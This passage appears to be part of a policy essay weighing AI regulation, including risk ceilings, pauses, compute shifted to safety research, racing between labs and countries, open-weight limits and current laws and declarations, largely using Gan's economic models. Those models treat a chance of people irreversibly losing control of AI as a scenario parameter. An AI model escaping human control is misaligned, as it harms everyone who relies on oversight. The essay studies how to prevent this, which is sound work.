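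That ceiling is too loose for someone who thinks the risk is modest. Three companies just below it would together create a risk of about 30% in a year. If the true total risk is 3%, the ceiling would hardly restrict anyone.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies what such a ceiling could achieve. The model covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The danger at any moment is

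λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S).

Here F is the AI's capability, F′ is how fast it rises, h is the danger of running a system at that capability, k is the danger of each step to a stronger system, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger of every later system.

The numbers come mainly from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan calls them a scenario, not an estimate. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI, which need not mean extinction. A month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

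In one policy, the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year and then follows its original path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two and a half years. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, no policy can keep the risk under the ceiling with a delay of a year or less.

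Another option is to shift computing power from customers to safety research, without delaying capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), the lab does this mostly early on. A 75% risk falls to 51%, a 25% risk falls to 14%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services.

A baseline risk of 75% is far from modest. The next table uses lower baselines, on the assumption that each policy still removes the same proportion of the risk. Gan's result at 25% roughly fits this assumption. The pause in the second row starts at the beginning of the period and moves capability researchers' computing power to safety research.

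| Policy | Delay | Risk left from 75% | Cut from a 5% baseline | Cut from a 0.38% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research, at customers' expense | None | 51% | 2.4 points | 0.18 points |
| One-year pause with safety research | 1 year | 15% | 4.4 points | 0.34 points |
| A year of safety research, then the original path | 1 year | 8% | 4.7 points | 0.36 points |

If AI would end all ordinary deaths, a one-year delay must cut extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. Both one-year delays meet that standard at a baseline risk of 5%. Neither does at the superforecasters' 0.38%, though both would be worthwhile at that baseline if AI instead added 20 years to each life. If AI services are worth 10% of US GDP, losing 13% of them over five years costs about $2 trillion, which raises the required cut by only 0.06 points.

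These results favor regulation mainly because Gan assumes that safety research works very well. If the research produces nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. In that case, a limit that slows capability research throughout the period raises the risk by 5.4 points, and a year-long pause starting in month 15 raises it by 7.7. An early pause still lowers it by 4.7, because computing power accumulates during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if catching up quickly is especially dangerous.

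Moving computing power to safety research without a delay is therefore the easiest of the three policies to justify for people alive today. But regulators would struggle to enforce it, because safety research and capability research look alike and often overlap. Gan also finds that customers can lose less if the computing power comes from capability research, and that one leading lab's 2026 accounts fit this case. However, Gan measures the loss in AI services, not lives, and cutting capability research would delay any cures.

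### Why a rule has to bind every company

As Russell observed, a company can hardly slow down by itself, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that investors have already staked money on rapid development. Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. Each lab counts only its own losses, so it ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.083, which is about 8 percentage points when the total is small. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

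The race between the three labs takes 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to that level, the risk falls to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

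The common rule in this model is close to a pause. It cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and extends development from 18 months to 69. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, the remaining risk is 47%. The model can't reproduce the assumed race when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, so its figures don't apply directly to a modest risk. The basic point still holds, because a company ignores other people's losses whether the risk is 1% or 75%.

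### Limits on open release

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and a regulator can no longer enforce a ceiling or a recall. A ban on such releases would hurt researchers and businesses that rely on free models.

Openness can also reduce the danger by removing the reward for hurrying. In Gan's race model, labs that immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable could not get ahead of one another, so they would slow to the best common pace. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and published findings also reach rivals abroad.

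The last problem matters in the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), where the country in second place gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Halving that flow gives the leader about three more months in which it can safely pause, and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. The model doesn't separate open release from theft or published papers, so it can't show how much of the gain would come from limiting open release.

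A modest risk could justify withholding the weights of systems that tests show to have dangerous abilities, since most models would stay open. The same risk is a much weaker reason to restrict all open models, especially if developers in other countries would publish equally capable ones.

### Pauses and bans

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the group's Plan A, the US and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group also thinks the US government could already order American companies to slow down, with little preparation. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown.

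A pause helps mainly through the safety research done during it, so its timing matters. In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a one-year pause is immediately. If stronger systems make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early becomes useless later, the best starting time moves to month nine. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause therefore depends on early safety research being much less useful than later research.

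A five-year pause is harder to justify than a one-year pause. If AI would add 20 years to each life, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.25 percentage points. If AI would end all ordinary deaths, the pause would have to cut it by about 3.8 points. The superforecasters should reject the pause in both cases. The AI experts, who put the risk at 3%, could accept it in the first case if it removed nearly half of that risk.

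A permanent ban gives up all the benefits of the systems it covers. If a ban would remove a 5% risk of extinction, someone with 40 years left to live should prefer it only if they expect safe AI to add less than about two years to their life. The limit is five months at a 1% risk and just over four years at 10%. People who expect AI to cure common diseases should therefore oppose a permanent ban at any modest risk, unless less dangerous AI could provide most of the same cures. A ban could make sense to people who expect little from AI, but it would have to work everywhere.

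### How strong rules could backfire

Strong rules in one country could raise the risk for everyone if a rival country keeps racing. In Gan's two-country model, the second country is six months behind and does safety research half as well. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling, the risk rises to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, so the rival catches up and both countries run such systems at once.

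Other unilateral rules reduce the risk more. If the leading country pauses for a year but continues safety research, the risk falls to 29%, because the leader resumes before its rival overtakes it. A rule that limits capability research throughout and increases safety research reduces the risk to 41%. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the other country's AI remains dangerous, the pause leaves a risk of 94%, compared with 99% without it.

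An agreement between the two countries would be safer, but Gan finds that it may not last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster, and the other would have less time to respond. In Gan's model, both countries have reason to comply for 18.9 months. This extends to 25.5 months if they also commit to equal safety research, and to 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, still well short of Plan A's five years. A lower baseline risk makes agreement harder, because the countries gain less from cooperating. At the model's own 25% risk for a full-speed race, the agreement breaks down almost immediately if monitoring costs the normal amount.

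There are ways to make cheating harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules, and a ban on selling advanced chips to uncertified countries. These measures would also discourage developers from moving to places with weak rules. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Counting chips may be easier than detecting secret research on chips a country already has.

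Regulation could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford licenses more easily than small ones, and an agency that can stop any AI project could favor its friends or exempt the government's own military systems. But if one company or country won the AI race outright, that would concentrate power too. A licensing law can reduce the danger of concentrated power if it covers only the most powerful systems, applies to government projects, allows appeals to a court and expires unless the legislature renews it.

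These side effects explain why a 10% risk and an 80% risk may call for different rules when only people alive today count. Suppose a strict international pause would halve the risk of extinction but bring a 6% chance of some equally bad disaster. The pause would cut the total danger by about 34 percentage points if the baseline risk were 80%, but raise it by about one point if the baseline were 10%. The deaths caused by delay widen the gap, since they are the same at both baselines. Two people who both fear extinction may therefore have good reason to disagree about a particular law.

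Supporters of a pause sometimes reply that a one-year pause, timed for when AI reaches human level, could cut the risk by more than ten percentage points and provide half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Someone who puts the risk without a pause at 10% can't accept the first figure, because it exceeds the whole risk. They could still reject a ten-year pause and support a one-year pause if it cut the risk by a point or two without serious side effects.

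Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to raise the risk of extinction, and they prefer policies that would help even if that risk were negligible. A rule that protects AI systems from theft could qualify, because it also prevents ordinary crime. A reader of their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

A test that requires a rule to prevent more ordinary harm than it costs gives the risk of extinction no weight. A rule that costs $10 billion and prevents $9 billion of ordinary harm would fail, even if it also cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. The test is a good way to find rules that nearly everyone can support, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a rule.

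Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that governments avoid overregulating AI now, while building the capacity to regulate it competently once the need becomes clear. This approach suits a modest and uncertain risk, because training inspectors and learning to monitor chips costs little compared with stopping AI. It fails if the need becomes clear too late. Even people who want to prepare for very powerful AI find it hard to choose the right measures. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals look excellent until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

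### What governments and companies do now

Most current AI safety law in the US is at the weak end of the range. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. It protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The present-people argument supports both laws at any modest risk, since their burdens are so small. It also supports a power to block releases if that would cut the risk by a few thousandths of a percentage point without a long delay.

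The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must decide in advance which risks are acceptable, assess dangers such as loss of control, and proceed only if the risks stay within their limits. The system resembles licensing, except that developers largely set their own limits and need no permit before release. Limits set independently would fit the argument better, because a developer ignores most of the losses it might cause.

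The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is one of two recent declarations that rely on companies' cooperation. In it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would also do more capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4%.

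In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, six countries and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both declarations are worth having, given how small a burden they impose, but neither can stop a company from taking a risk.

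Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked for a much stronger restriction in a lawsuit filed on November 12. They want a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reports. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. An order with no end date would effectively ban this work at the five companies, while their rivals could continue. A modest risk doesn't justify that for people who expect large benefits from AI. An order that lasted only until the companies met a safety standard would be closer to a license and easier to defend. But a judge would have to choose the standard, and OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI belong to democratic processes, not to any one lab or interest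 group.

Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

Such a short delay would do very little harm to people alive today. Even if AI would end all ordinary deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Giving everyone else two or three extra days to prepare is unlikely to cut the risk that much, but six weeks of work on security and alignment might. A law requiring every leading developer to do the same work would protect people from more than one company's mistakes, and careful companies would not fall behind by doing it.
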